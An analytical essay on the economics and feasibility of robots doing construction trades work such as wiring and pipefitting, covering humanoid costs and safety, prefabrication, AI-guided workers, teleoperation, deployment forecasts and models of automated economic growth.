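This calculation leaves out supervision. Suppose one person who costs $30 an hour looks after four robots, and the employer pays for supervision only while the robots are running. Each robot runs 134.4 hours a week, so its share is $7.50 an hour, or $1,008 a week. Each robot then loses about $200 a week and never pays for itself.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the inputs are illustrative, and none comes from measurements of robots doing trades work.

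| Assumptions | Value of work per week | Supervision per week | Time to repay the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of human speed, 80% uptime, four robots per supervisor, $30,000 price | $806 | $1,008 | Never |
| Price falls to $15,000 | $806 | $1,008 | Never |
| Uptime rises to 95% | $958 | $1,197 | Never |
| Speed rises to half of human speed | $2,016 | $1,008 | 30 weeks |
| One supervisor for 20 robots | $806 | $202 | 50 weeks |

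Speed and supervision matter most because they determine whether the robot earns anything. At one fifth of human speed, it does $6 worth of work an hour, while a quarter of a supervisor's time costs $7.50. A lower purchase price doesn't change this hourly loss, and running the robot for more hours adds to it.

If supervisors and tradespeople cost the same, each supervisor has to supervise more than five robots that work at one fifth of human speed, or more than two that work at half speed. Union electricians usually cost much more than $30 an hour, which would shorten the payback time for a robot that already makes money, but wouldn't make the four-robot case profitable if the supervisor were also an electrician. With a remote supervisor at $15 an hour, each robot in that case would net about $300 a week and pay for itself in just under two years.

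Speed is hard to increase without losing reliability, since robots often move slowly to avoid errors when they touch things.

The assumption that robots work around the clock is also doubtful on a building site. DEWALT and August Robotics' floor-drilling robots each spent only about 200 to 450 hours drilling in roughly a year. A $30,000 robot that matched a person's speed, needed no supervisor and worked 450 hours a year would save $13,500 a year and take more than two years to pay for itself.

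### How many robots can one person look after?

The answer depends mainly on how often each robot needs help. Suppose a robot takes five minutes per step and needs help with 1% of steps, or about once every 500 minutes. If helping takes ten minutes each time, one person could in theory look after 50 robots. If the robots need help with 5% of steps, the limit is ten robots.

The practical limits are lower because robots call for help at random times and stand idle while they wait. If the supervisor keeps half her time free to avoid queues, she can look after 25 robots that need help on 1% of steps, or five that need it on 5%. With five robots, supervision costs as much as the work is worth, which leaves nothing to pay for the robots. With 25, each robot would pay for itself in about 47 weeks.

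This works only if the robot can detect when it needs help. If someone has to watch it constantly in case it leaves a terminal loose, the employer pays $30 an hour for supervision and gets $6 worth of work.

The number of robots per person varies widely in practice. At Kajima's dam, three people controlled 20 machines. At that ratio, the slow robot in the example would earn about $200 a week after costs and take almost three years to pay for itself. Solar farms use about two people per panel-lifting robot, although those people also fasten the panels. Regulation could also limit the ratio. States that cap apprentices often allow only one to three per electrician, and a robot working at one fifth of human speed would lose money at any of those ratios.

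### What a working humanoid costs now

Agility, which makes the Digit humanoid, published its planned prices in September 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that the new Digit 5 will cost about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Customers can also rent one for about $8,500 a month after a $25,000 deployment fee.

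At one fifth of human speed and 80% uptime, a robot does about $42,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. After the annual fee, a customer who bought a Digit would have about $6,000 of that left. Recovering $220,000 would then take more than 35 years, but Agility assumes that the robot will last five years.

The rent equals the pay for 283 hours of work a month at $30 an hour. With 80% uptime the robot would run for 584 hours a month, so it would have to work at almost half of human speed to cover the rent, not counting the deployment fee or any supervision. For warehouse work, Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, estimates that Digit matches the cost of labour at about 330 operating hours a month, or two shifts, if an hour of its work is equal to an hour of a person's.

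Prices will probably fall. According to Sankar, an investor who analysed the filing, the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, and Agility hopes to reduce that to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Binder's $30,000 is therefore Agility's long-term target for the parts alone. Binder notes that Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-size humanoid.

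Understanding AI reports that the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying a robot, so a $30,000 machine would cost more than $60,000 by the time it is working. Robots may also become obsolete before they wear out. Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, and Sankar suspects that most of this was for older Digits that would not last the full five years.

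### Heat and batteries

An uptime of 80% is optimistic for some current robots. An electric motor heats up even when it is only holding a position. Its force is roughly proportional to the current, but the heat is proportional to the current squared, so doubling the load roughly quadruples the heat. Crouching heats a humanoid's knee motors especially, because they have to hold up much of its weight.

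In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University used TWIST, a system that makes a humanoid robot copy an operator's movements. Understanding AI reports that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, and that if the researchers kept going too long, the robot shut down and collapsed. A person was controlling the robot, so better AI alone would not have fixed the problem.

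Unitree's G1 has improved but still overheats. A year or two ago it could carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes and then had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes. It is now available between 33% and 60% of the time because of cooling breaks. This may be a problem with cheap motors more than with humanoids in general, since Unitree tries hard to keep its prices low. Factory arms work for whole shifts, so overheating is only a weak objection to Binder's claim that hardware isn't the bottleneck, at least for robots that don't have to carry their own weight on legs.

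Batteries have improved quickly, at least by one manufacturer's figures. 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports that the previous Digit ran for two hours for every hour it spent charging, which limited it to about 16 hours of work a day. Agility says Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine, a ratio of ten to one. That would allow almost 22 hours of work a day, and the company is aiming for more than 20. To charge that fast, a charger must supply at least ten times the robot's average power, which is easy to arrange in a warehouse but harder in a half-built factory running on temporary power.

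### Strength, wear and dust

Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds, up from 35, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). That is enough for many fittings and lengths of conduit, but not for the solar panels that Rosendin's robots handle, which weigh 80 to 100 pounds. Digit's maximum reach is about 2.2 metres, so it would need a lift or a platform to work on most factory ceilings. It weighs 129 kilograms, which would take up a good part of a small lift's capacity.

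A robot's hands wear out because they are used so often. A robot that closed its hand every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would close it 2.6 million times a year. If jointed fingers wear out as quickly as Brooks fears, replacing them could be expensive. A hand that cost $5,000 and lasted 1,000 hours would add $5 to the cost of each hour of work, and a robot at one fifth of human speed does only $6 worth of work in that hour. Digit has a standard mount that lets its owner swap a five-fingered hand for a claw, pincher or paddle, so a robot doing rough work could use a simpler attachment.

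Drilling and cutting concrete produce abrasive dust that gets into a robot's joints and fans. Manufacturers can seal a robot against dust and rain, but a sealed case makes it harder for the motors to lose heat. In cold weather, fast charging below freezing can damage ordinary lithium-ion batteries. In a semiconductor cleanroom, the robot must not shed particles from its own joints or cables.

### Why not just switch it off?

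Factory arms are comparatively easy to stop because pressing a button cuts the power and brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so switching it off makes it fall over. If Digit 5's centre of mass dropped 75 centimetres, the fall would release as much energy as a 10-kilogram toolbox falling almost 10 metres.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that early Digit robots had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever it lost contact with the controller. The next version had an onboard safety computer that could override the main software and bring the robot to a controlled stop before the power went off. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind barriers.

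A controlled stop also requires the legs to work. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI about a few robots that suddenly began to fall over after a long time in the field. A leg failed when the robot crouched, but worked normally if the robot stood up again. Engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing. Crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so short tests would not have revealed it.

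Ruling out rare faults like this takes a huge amount of operating time. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across its customers' sites. Even if no robot had fallen in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that falls happen less than once every 21,700 hours or so (65,000 ÷ 3). Agility has an order for 1,000 robots. If each worked 20 hours a day, there could still be almost one fall a day across the fleet.

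Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, likewise distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case" (Robotics & Automation News, *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026). An average success rate helps estimate how much work a robot will do, but is little help in estimating how badly the robot could hurt someone.

Digit 5 is supposed to work near people without barriers. It uses sensors and a dedicated computer to detect anyone nearby, then moves away, stops or sits down. A seated robot falls a much shorter distance if its power fails. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. According to *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), working in shared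 spaces was still a development objective in November 2026. Agility expects to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027.

A robot that stops for people would lose more time on a crowded building site than in a warehouse. If someone walked past every five minutes and the robot lost 30 seconds each time, it would lose 10% of its working day. It also couldn't sit down safely on a ladder or a narrow scaffold.

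Wheeled robots avoid much of the danger of falling, because a wide, heavy base stays upright without power. They are also cheaper, but they can't climb stairs and have trouble on rough ground, and a site may have plenty of both until the floors and lifts are finished. The humanoid maker 1X has kept legs on its robot but made it light and flexible so that a fall does less harm. Even so, Understanding AI notes that the company is excluding families with young children from its home tests.

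### Safety standards for balancing robots

Robot makers don't yet have an agreed international standard for proving that a balancing robot is safe at work. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. Companies were already using balancing robots when the proposal appeared.

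The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft in mid-2026. National standards bodies normally have to comment and vote on at least one later draft before ISO publishes a standard. Germany's standards body has begun preparing a European version, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, October 2026) described the rules for humanoids without fences as far from ready, even though companies planned to release such robots within 18 months.

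Other standards cover parts of the problem. In the United States, ANSI lists a 2026 standard on what users must do to operate industrial mobile robots safely, and an industry group is writing a technical report on balancing robots. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports a first international standard for testing how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, but the standard doesn't measure the danger to people nearby. Researchers have given standards relatively little attention. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls.

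ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers and employers also have legal duties. A new European machinery regulation takes effect in early 2027, and employers in the United States are responsible for workplace safety whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, a contractor who wants to use a humanoid has little agreed guidance on how to show that it is safe, and may have to show this again for each site.

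The ISO draft would apply to workplaces that keep the public out, including ones with uneven ground, so many building sites should qualify. But it doesn't cover extreme climates, underground use, explosive gas or dust, or dangerous loads such as acids. It also excludes robots whose travel is entirely under a remote operator's control, so a fully teleoperated humanoid would need separate rules. ISO plans a second part on how to introduce balancing robots into particular workplaces, which is what most of a contractor's questions would be about.

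## Can the work be changed so that it needs less dexterity?

Builders can do much of the work of supplying a production machine with gas and power in workshops, instead of welding gas lines from a ladder or feeding cables through a crowded ceiling. Designers can also choose parts that are easier for robots to handle. AI could make tradespeople more productive by directing them while they do the manual work.

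### Building in workshops

Prefabrication means making parts of a building in a workshop and assembling them on site. There, the materials arrive at the same bench each time, a jig keeps them aligned, and nobody has to work around ducts that another crew has installed. This removes much of the variation that makes site work hard for robots, although people still do most of the assembly.

Managers from Exyte, a company that builds chip plants, describe a typical project in Town + Gown's *Lean Off-Site Manufacturing Case Study* (2022). Workers in Albany, New York, built 108 racks of pipes, ducts and cable trays for the level below a cleanroom. Each rack was 45 feet long, 7 feet wide and 6 feet high, so it fitted in a standard trailer. At the plant, a crew lifted each rack onto a temporary platform, slid it into its bay on skates and clamped it to the building's steel.

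The joints between such units need careful design, because small errors in the building and the units add up there. Designers try to use few joints, put them where people can reach them and leave some room for adjustment. A clamp can slide along a beam before a worker tightens it, and a flexible hose can connect two pipes that don't quite line up. If a line needs rigid pipe, a fitter still has to cut the last piece to match the gap. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a data-centre cooling unit that needs only two connections to the water loops and one to the power supply.

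### How much labour does prefabrication save?

Exyte's managers said that building racks off site typically cuts the cost of the work by 20 to 30%. They reported a "major reduction" in hours on site, but gave no number.

Bontigui and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis give more detail for data centres. They modelled a 50-megawatt hall, partly to check vendors' claims.

| | Built on site | Fully modular |
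|---|---|---|
| Site hours for mechanical, electrical and plumbing work | 600,000 | 225,000 |
| Time from groundbreaking until ready for servers | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Cost per megawatt | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |

In estimates for a model building, licensed electricians' hours on site fall by about 85%. People in the module factories take over some of the estimated 375,000 hours of work removed from the site.

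Construction time falls by only about 36%, much less than site hours do. At the midpoints of the ranges Bontigui and colleagues give, groundworks take 5 months, the structure 3.5, the mechanical and electrical work 9, and commissioning 4.5. Even if the mechanical and electrical work took no time, the other stages would still take 13 of the original 22 months. Permits take another year or so beforehand.

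Vendors often claim larger savings, usually for a smaller part of the job. Martucci's *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%* (2026) reports that the equipment maker Flex claims a 30% saving in construction time, which is close to the model's figure. Giga Energy's *Introducing GigaBase* claims that ready-made power and water links between modules cut field labour by up to 90%. For chip plants, LesicoPP's *Labor Shortage in Semiconductor Fab Construction* gives a 25% shorter schedule and cost savings of up to 10%, but LesicoPP sells prefabricated piping.

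Amazon's Project Houdini may soon provide better evidence. Its factories build sections of data hall and ship them on trailers. Bontigui and colleagues say this cuts installation from as much as 15 weeks to two or three, and can save more than 50,000 hours of electricians' work on site per module. That figure presumably covers a whole hall rather than one module, since 50,000 hours is about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Sherwood News, citing Business Insider, says Amazon still hopes to achieve these savings.

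Most records from finished work are about a building's outer shell. At the Stargate data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, crews put up 15 to 20 factory-made wall panels a day and made each building weatherproof in under eight weeks. The site still needed over 9,000 workers at its peak.

### What is left to do on site

Crews still have to prepare the ground, pour the foundations and connect everything. A chip plant can have up to 2,000 production machines and well over 100,000 points where they connect to power, gas, water, exhaust and data, according to Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*. If each connection took five hours, including tests, 100,000 of them would take 500,000 hours, much less than the 4 to 8 million hours that peak construction at Clay would take for one fab. Prefabrication could save a lot of labour even if people made every final connection by hand.

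Commissioning a data centre takes three to eight months, and much of it has to happen on site because the grid supply, generators and batteries first come together there. Factories can do some of the earlier tests. For TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York State, the factory started up the power units and tested how they ran before shipping them, according to Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*. But a long truck journey can shake connections loose, so operators repeat some tests after delivery.

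The fastest construction schedules deserve caution. The data-centre builder Fluidstack says its new design can deliver up to 400 megawatts in six months, according to ServerNews' *400 МВт за полгода* (2026). The largest such projects currently take several years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bontigui and colleagues warn that some schedules of six to nine months depend on cutting commissioning short, so faults may show up only once the building is in use.

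### The new limits

Transport limits the size and weight of a module. In the United States, a truck needs a special permit if its load is more than 8.5 feet wide or if the truck and load together weigh more than 80,000 pounds, which leaves about 24 tons for the module. Exyte's racks were narrow enough, but the same case study includes two pipe bridges, each 16 feet wide and 80 feet long, that needed a road escort. Loads much wider than that can require engineers to check the bridges along the route, which takes one to three weeks per state. The site also needs a crane that can lift the module from where the crane stands. One large model can lift about 600 tons close to its base but only 10 tons 104 metres away.

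**Early decisions.** A site crew can often move a pipe after work has begun, but an off-site factory needs final drawings before it starts. Yue says off-site work requires designers, builders and equipment installers to agree on their plans early. That is difficult in a chip plant, where the pipework depends on the choice of machines. Standard designs help. Exyte says its standard blocks let it complete about 80% of a data centre's design before adapting it to a customer.

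Factory-made units are supposed to need less rework, passing over 95% of inspection points the first time, compared with 60 to 70% for work done on site. But some operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had been unreliable and crews had to go out and fix them. A workshop can also repeat a mistake. If the drawing puts a pipe two inches too far left, the workshop may build dozens of racks that way before anyone tries to install the first one.

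**Factory capacity.** Customers wait more than 12 months for modules from Vertiv, one of the largest suppliers. That is longer than the roughly eight months modular construction saves, so a builder has to order well before breaking ground.

If demand grows, workshops may produce enough similar units to justify using robots. A workshop in Singapore made more than 1,000 modules for one project in Malaysia, according to Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects*. A robot that learned to fit a bracket there could do it thousands of times at the same bench, whereas on a building site it would have to move and find its position again for each bracket.

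### Designing for robots

Binder argues that production demands dexterity because people designed every process around workers with hands. Just as AI programming agents don't type on keyboards, a robot doesn't have to hold a drill and pull the trigger if the drill is mounted on its arm. The robots that drill ceilings and data-centre floors already work this way.

Designers can also replace the parts that robots handle worst. Many data centres distribute power through busway, rigid metal bars in a long casing, instead of separate cables. A rigid section is much easier for a robot to keep track of than a flexible cable, though the robot would still have to lift it overhead and tighten the bolts properly. Ready-made plugs would save a robot from stripping wires and screwing them into terminals.

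Visual markers can help a robot find the socket. A marker is typically a printed black-and-white square of known size. It looks smaller when further away and distorted when tilted, so software can calculate its position and angle from where its four corners appear in the camera image. If the designer has recorded where the socket is relative to the marker, the robot can find the socket even when a cable partly hides it. *OV-PEAR*'s method for inserting USB plugs tolerated small errors in the starting position, so the position calculated from a marker doesn't have to be exact to be useful.

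These changes have drawbacks. Robots need room to reach the parts, and cleanroom space is expensive. Every extra connector is a place where a wire can overheat or a pipe can leak, which is one reason builders weld many joints in high-purity gas lines.

The larger objection is that redesigning existing plants, or machines made in small numbers, is expensive. Suppose new fittings cost $1 million to design and test, and save 50 hours of a technician's time per machine each year at $30 an hour. With 1,000 machines in use, the fittings would save $1.5 million a year and pay for themselves in about eight months, but with 20 machines this would take 33 years, even if the fittings cost nothing to make.

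Older factories are especially hard to adapt. Exyte says that connecting new equipment to older systems can require complicated hardware changes and custom software, and that existing sites often have little room for large modules. So Binder's point applies best to new factories and to machines made in large numbers, but much of the repair work will be on older equipment for decades.

Even where redesign is worthwhile, it may help people before it helps robots. In Shan and colleagues' test, an AI-controlled arm took over six minutes on average to insert a connector, which a person can usually do in a few seconds. If a factory replaces screw terminals with plugs, workers with little training can do the wiring quickly, so a robot would save less labour.

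### Could AI direct human workers instead?

The research group Forethought expects AI to transform manual work before robots can do it. In this scenario, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch what they do, give them advice and coordinate whole projects. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which calls itself a rough research note, estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

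2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The estimate of twice as much output per worker comes from studies suggesting that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI advice could probably close part of that gap by helping people avoid mistakes and choose better methods. But some workers are also faster because they are stronger or have skills that take years of practice, such as a pipefitter's feel for a joint, and instructions can't quickly replace these.

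The threefold gain from better organisation assumes that AI could make the average firm as productive as the top ones. Those firms may have better machines, more valuable products or more skilled staff, so good management may explain only part of their lead. If they do employ better workers, multiplying by both two and three counts some of that advantage twice.

Construction may have more room for this kind of improvement than manufacturing. Suppose construction workers spend 30% of their time on effective work and factory workers spend 60%. If better planning raised the construction workers' share to 60%, their output would double. To triple it this way, they would have to spend 90% of their time on effective work, leaving only 10% for waiting, walking and fetching materials.

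For its last factor, Forethought assumes that AI will take over office jobs and that many office workers will move into manual work. Binder also thinks factories might employ more people during an investment boom, because higher prices for physical goods would make them more profitable to produce. But electricians train for four or five years. AI guidance might shorten that, though new workers would also need tools, supervision and space on site.

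The three factors also leave out materials and machines. Ten times as many factories would need roughly ten times as much steel, cable and production equipment. Better workers could help make those things, but giving operators better advice won't get much more steel out of a furnace that already runs day and night.

More cautious guesses of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5 would give about a threefold increase, still a very large change for an industry that struggles to find workers. The lower figure also shows how much the result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested together.

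### Trials of AI guidance

Early trials show that AI guidance can help people with unfamiliar physical tasks. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) describes a wearable assistant that nine people used for real assembly work. With its guidance, they made no critical assembly errors, and their average time fell from 542 seconds to 219. This speedup of about 2.5 times is larger than Forethought assumes. But the study was very small, and people who already know an assembly would probably gain less.

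Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested an assistant that displays instructions over the user's view of the real world. They developed it for tasks ranging from cooking to battlefield medicine and found that it improved task completion. None of these results shows how an assistant would affect a crew of experienced electricians who used it for months.

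Gains in ordinary jobs may be smaller. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 14% more issues per hour. That was office work with much older AI, so the result is only a rough guide to how much today's models could help a technician.

An assistant also has to notice mistakes without someone asking about them. *Omni-Life* (2026) tests AI systems that watch and listen in real time. In one case, a person asked a model to watch them assemble a toy vehicle and point out any errors. The model commented in the first second, then stayed silent when the person put the excavator arm on backwards about 22 seconds later. This is one failure by one model, but a technician relying on such an assistant might assume silence meant the work was correct.

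*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, says a useful assistant must keep track of the work through interruptions and distinguish harmless variations from errors. It recommends judging assistants by completion time, rework, first-pass quality and the worker's workload, because a system can recognise every part correctly and still slow people down. Contractors could measure all of these on a normal job.

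Workers may not accept constant recording, particularly if employers also use it to discipline them or set their pay. Electricians might also object that wearing the cameras could help automate their own jobs, because companies such as Generalist AI and Dyna Robotics train robots on this kind of first-person recording of skilled work.

### Remote workers

Teleoperation could bring in labour from places where it is cheaper or easier to find. An operator could work from another country, take a night shift without travelling, or switch between sites in a few seconds. Builders already pay a lot to get people to remote sites. Bontigui and colleagues report that the data-centre developer Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to Abilene, and that overtime and site premiums bring the effective cost of a field electrician to about $63 an hour.

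Whether this saves money depends largely on speed. To match the labour cost of an electrician at $63 an hour, a remote operator at $15 an hour has to work at about a quarter of the electrician's speed, and an operator at $30 an hour at about half. The robot and its maintenance add to the cost. Work through teleoperated arms often takes several times as long as work by hand, so the savings would be small or negative for many jobs. At a quarter of human speed, a contractor would also need four operators and four robots to replace one electrician, so teleoperation is a poor way to make up for a large shortage of electricians.

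Controlling a robot from far away adds a delay. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between places 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay is too long when a part slips or jams, so the robot needs its own force-limiting controller, like the one on the AI-controlled arm in Shan and colleagues' test.

Remote workers would be more useful if they stepped in only when robots got stuck. One person might then look after many robots, and recordings of each intervention could help train the robots to recover by themselves. For the most delicate wiring and pipework, robots would still need help so often that sending an electrician or a pipefitter would usually be cheaper.

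## When might robots do this work, and how much faster would factories go up?

Published forecasts of when robots will do varied work on building sites range from the early 2030s to several decades from now. At the optimistic end, the trade magazine Construction Management says in *Multi-skilled humanoid robots for construction sites are on their way* that large numbers of multi-skilled humanoids could be available for hire in the early 2030s.

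McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* puts large-scale use of humanoids perhaps a decade away, partly because they still have trouble getting around busy, changing sites. McKinsey says recent advances could bring that date forward, but it describes a modest role for humanoids even ten or more years from now. They might help pull wire or install pipe in tight spaces, while a person confirms their plans and deals with the harder problems.

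Understanding AI was more pessimistic in September 2026, expecting the remaining obstacles to take many years, perhaps decades, to overcome. Robots would have to handle unfamiliar objects, keep track of jobs that last for hours, and work safely near people without breaking down or costing too much. Faster progress in AI might not help with all of these problems, especially making legged robots safe.

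Binder and Forethought expect robots to follow quickly once AI can do people's cognitive work, but neither says when AI will reach that point. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that this uncertainty matters much more than a few extra years for AGI to spread. Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. It thinks companies would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone had perfected one.

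These views differ mainly on when AGI will arrive and whether it would also solve problems such as breakdowns and safety. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could accept most of Binder's argument and still agree that useful humanoids may be decades away.

### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to wire a new home by 2040, prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals by 2045, and solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by 2050. These dates estimate when one of the best-equipped laboratories could build such a system within a year if it chose to, so contractors would presumably have to wait longer.

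Binder notes that AI systems were already producing original proofs on long-standing open problems by August 2026. The researchers had expected this about 24 years later. They seem to have underestimated AI progress in general, so their 2040 date for wiring a house could be much too late. But they also expected AI to wire a house before it did advanced mathematics, and the opposite happened, so they seem to have underestimated how hard wiring is compared with mathematics. That second error would make the 2040 date too early, so it is unclear how to correct it.

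The answers also depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked nearly the same question about every occupation, the researchers' 50% date was 2116.

### The self-driving precedent

Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. Engineers need time to find out how well a method works and to make it reliable when a robot uses it alone.

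In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy each happen at a different speed. People make bad forecasts when they see rapid progress in a laboratory and expect deployment to be just as fast. He thinks a technology must be in large-scale use for more than 50 years before it reshapes the economy.

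Self-driving cars are his main example. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. A US government competition in 2007 made the idea seem practical, and in 2012 he rode on a highway in one of Google's early cars. In 2015 the head of Google's project said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In September 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running driverless taxis in 11 cities, but nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving car, according to Understanding AI.

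The example also shows a weakness in the ten-year rule, which gives a date only after someone decides which demonstration counts. By 2026, 39 years had passed since the Munich talk, 19 since the competition and 14 since the ride in Google's car. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If robots took as long from 2026 as self-driving cars have taken since 2015, they would be doing trades work in a limited number of favourable places by about 2037.

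Robots might still need a lot of human help. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Robots on a building site could have the same problem. One supervisor might manage 25 robots on most days, but couldn't help them all at once if they stopped because a batch of fittings didn't match the drawings.

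In some ways, building work should be easier to automate than driving. Vernon points out in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that construction robots can work alongside people, and that a board cut in the wrong place does less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian. A robot can also usually stop and wait, which is dangerous on a highway. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, while a robot electrician has to handle many kinds of objects. The precedent of self-driving cars is therefore good evidence that the last stage of development takes years, but weak evidence for any particular date.

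### What would prove the forecasts wrong?

Of these forecasters, only Brooks gives a firm deadline. The other dates in this table are one reasonable reading of vaguer statements.

| Forecast | What would count against it | Why it is hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Construction Management: available in large numbers early next decade | Contractors still can't hire such robots in 2035 | It says only that this could happen |
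| McKinsey: large-scale use perhaps a decade away | Widespread use by 2030, or almost none by the early 2040s | It allows for faster progress |
| Understanding AI: many years, maybe decades | Robots commonly do varied, hours-long jobs near people by 2030 | It gives no date |
| Brooks: robots' usable dexterity stays "pathetic" beyond 2036 | Robots in paid use have nearly human dexterity before then | He gives no measure of dexterity |
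| Binder: AGI brings capable robots | AI does every remote job, but robots still can't do most physical work several years later | Nobody can test it until AGI arrives |

Brooks could also be right about hands but wrong about the trades. A robot with a screwdriver and wire stripper mounted on its arms might wire a factory even if it remained much clumsier than a person at everything else.

### How fast could robots multiply?

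If robots could do everything a tradesperson can, they could build more robots and the factories to make them. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The first method asks how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years:

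5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

Forethought then assumes that AI could run factories two to four times as productively, which cuts the figure to a year or less. It acknowledges that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but considers this a small problem because builders have finished very ambitious ones in under a year.

The second method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

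But doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks. Factories now take one to two years to build, so Forethought calls this a 50-fold speedup and expects it to be extremely expensive. It therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI could replace the office work that goes into making robots.

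The one-year figure is towards the fast end of what this reasoning supports. Forethought's closing estimate is a few years, rather than months or decades. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket also doubled about every two years, growing by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks admits he didn't foresee. So complex hardware can spread quickly once it works, but a one-year doubling would be about twice as fast as these examples.

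Robots would also start from a small base. When Forethought made its estimate in May 2025, companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids. If the total doubled every year from 100,000, it would take almost seven years to reach 10 million.

### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Binder estimates that all physical production could double roughly every year if machines did all the work, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

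The calculation starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into cars and how much electricity goes into steel. Binder adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out. The fastest possible growth rate, g, is the highest one at which every industry can expand together if nobody consumes anything:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

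Here x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is the materials and services the industries use up, Dx is the output needed to replace worn-out buildings and equipment, and gBx is the new buildings and equipment they need to grow.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, leaving 40 cents to invest. If it takes 50 cents' worth of buildings and equipment to produce another dollar a year, the economy can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year (0.4 ÷ 0.5). With continuous compounding, output doubles in about ten months (ln 2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.87 years).

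*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the full account of Binder's method, adds costs and delays one at a time. These results are for factories that run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
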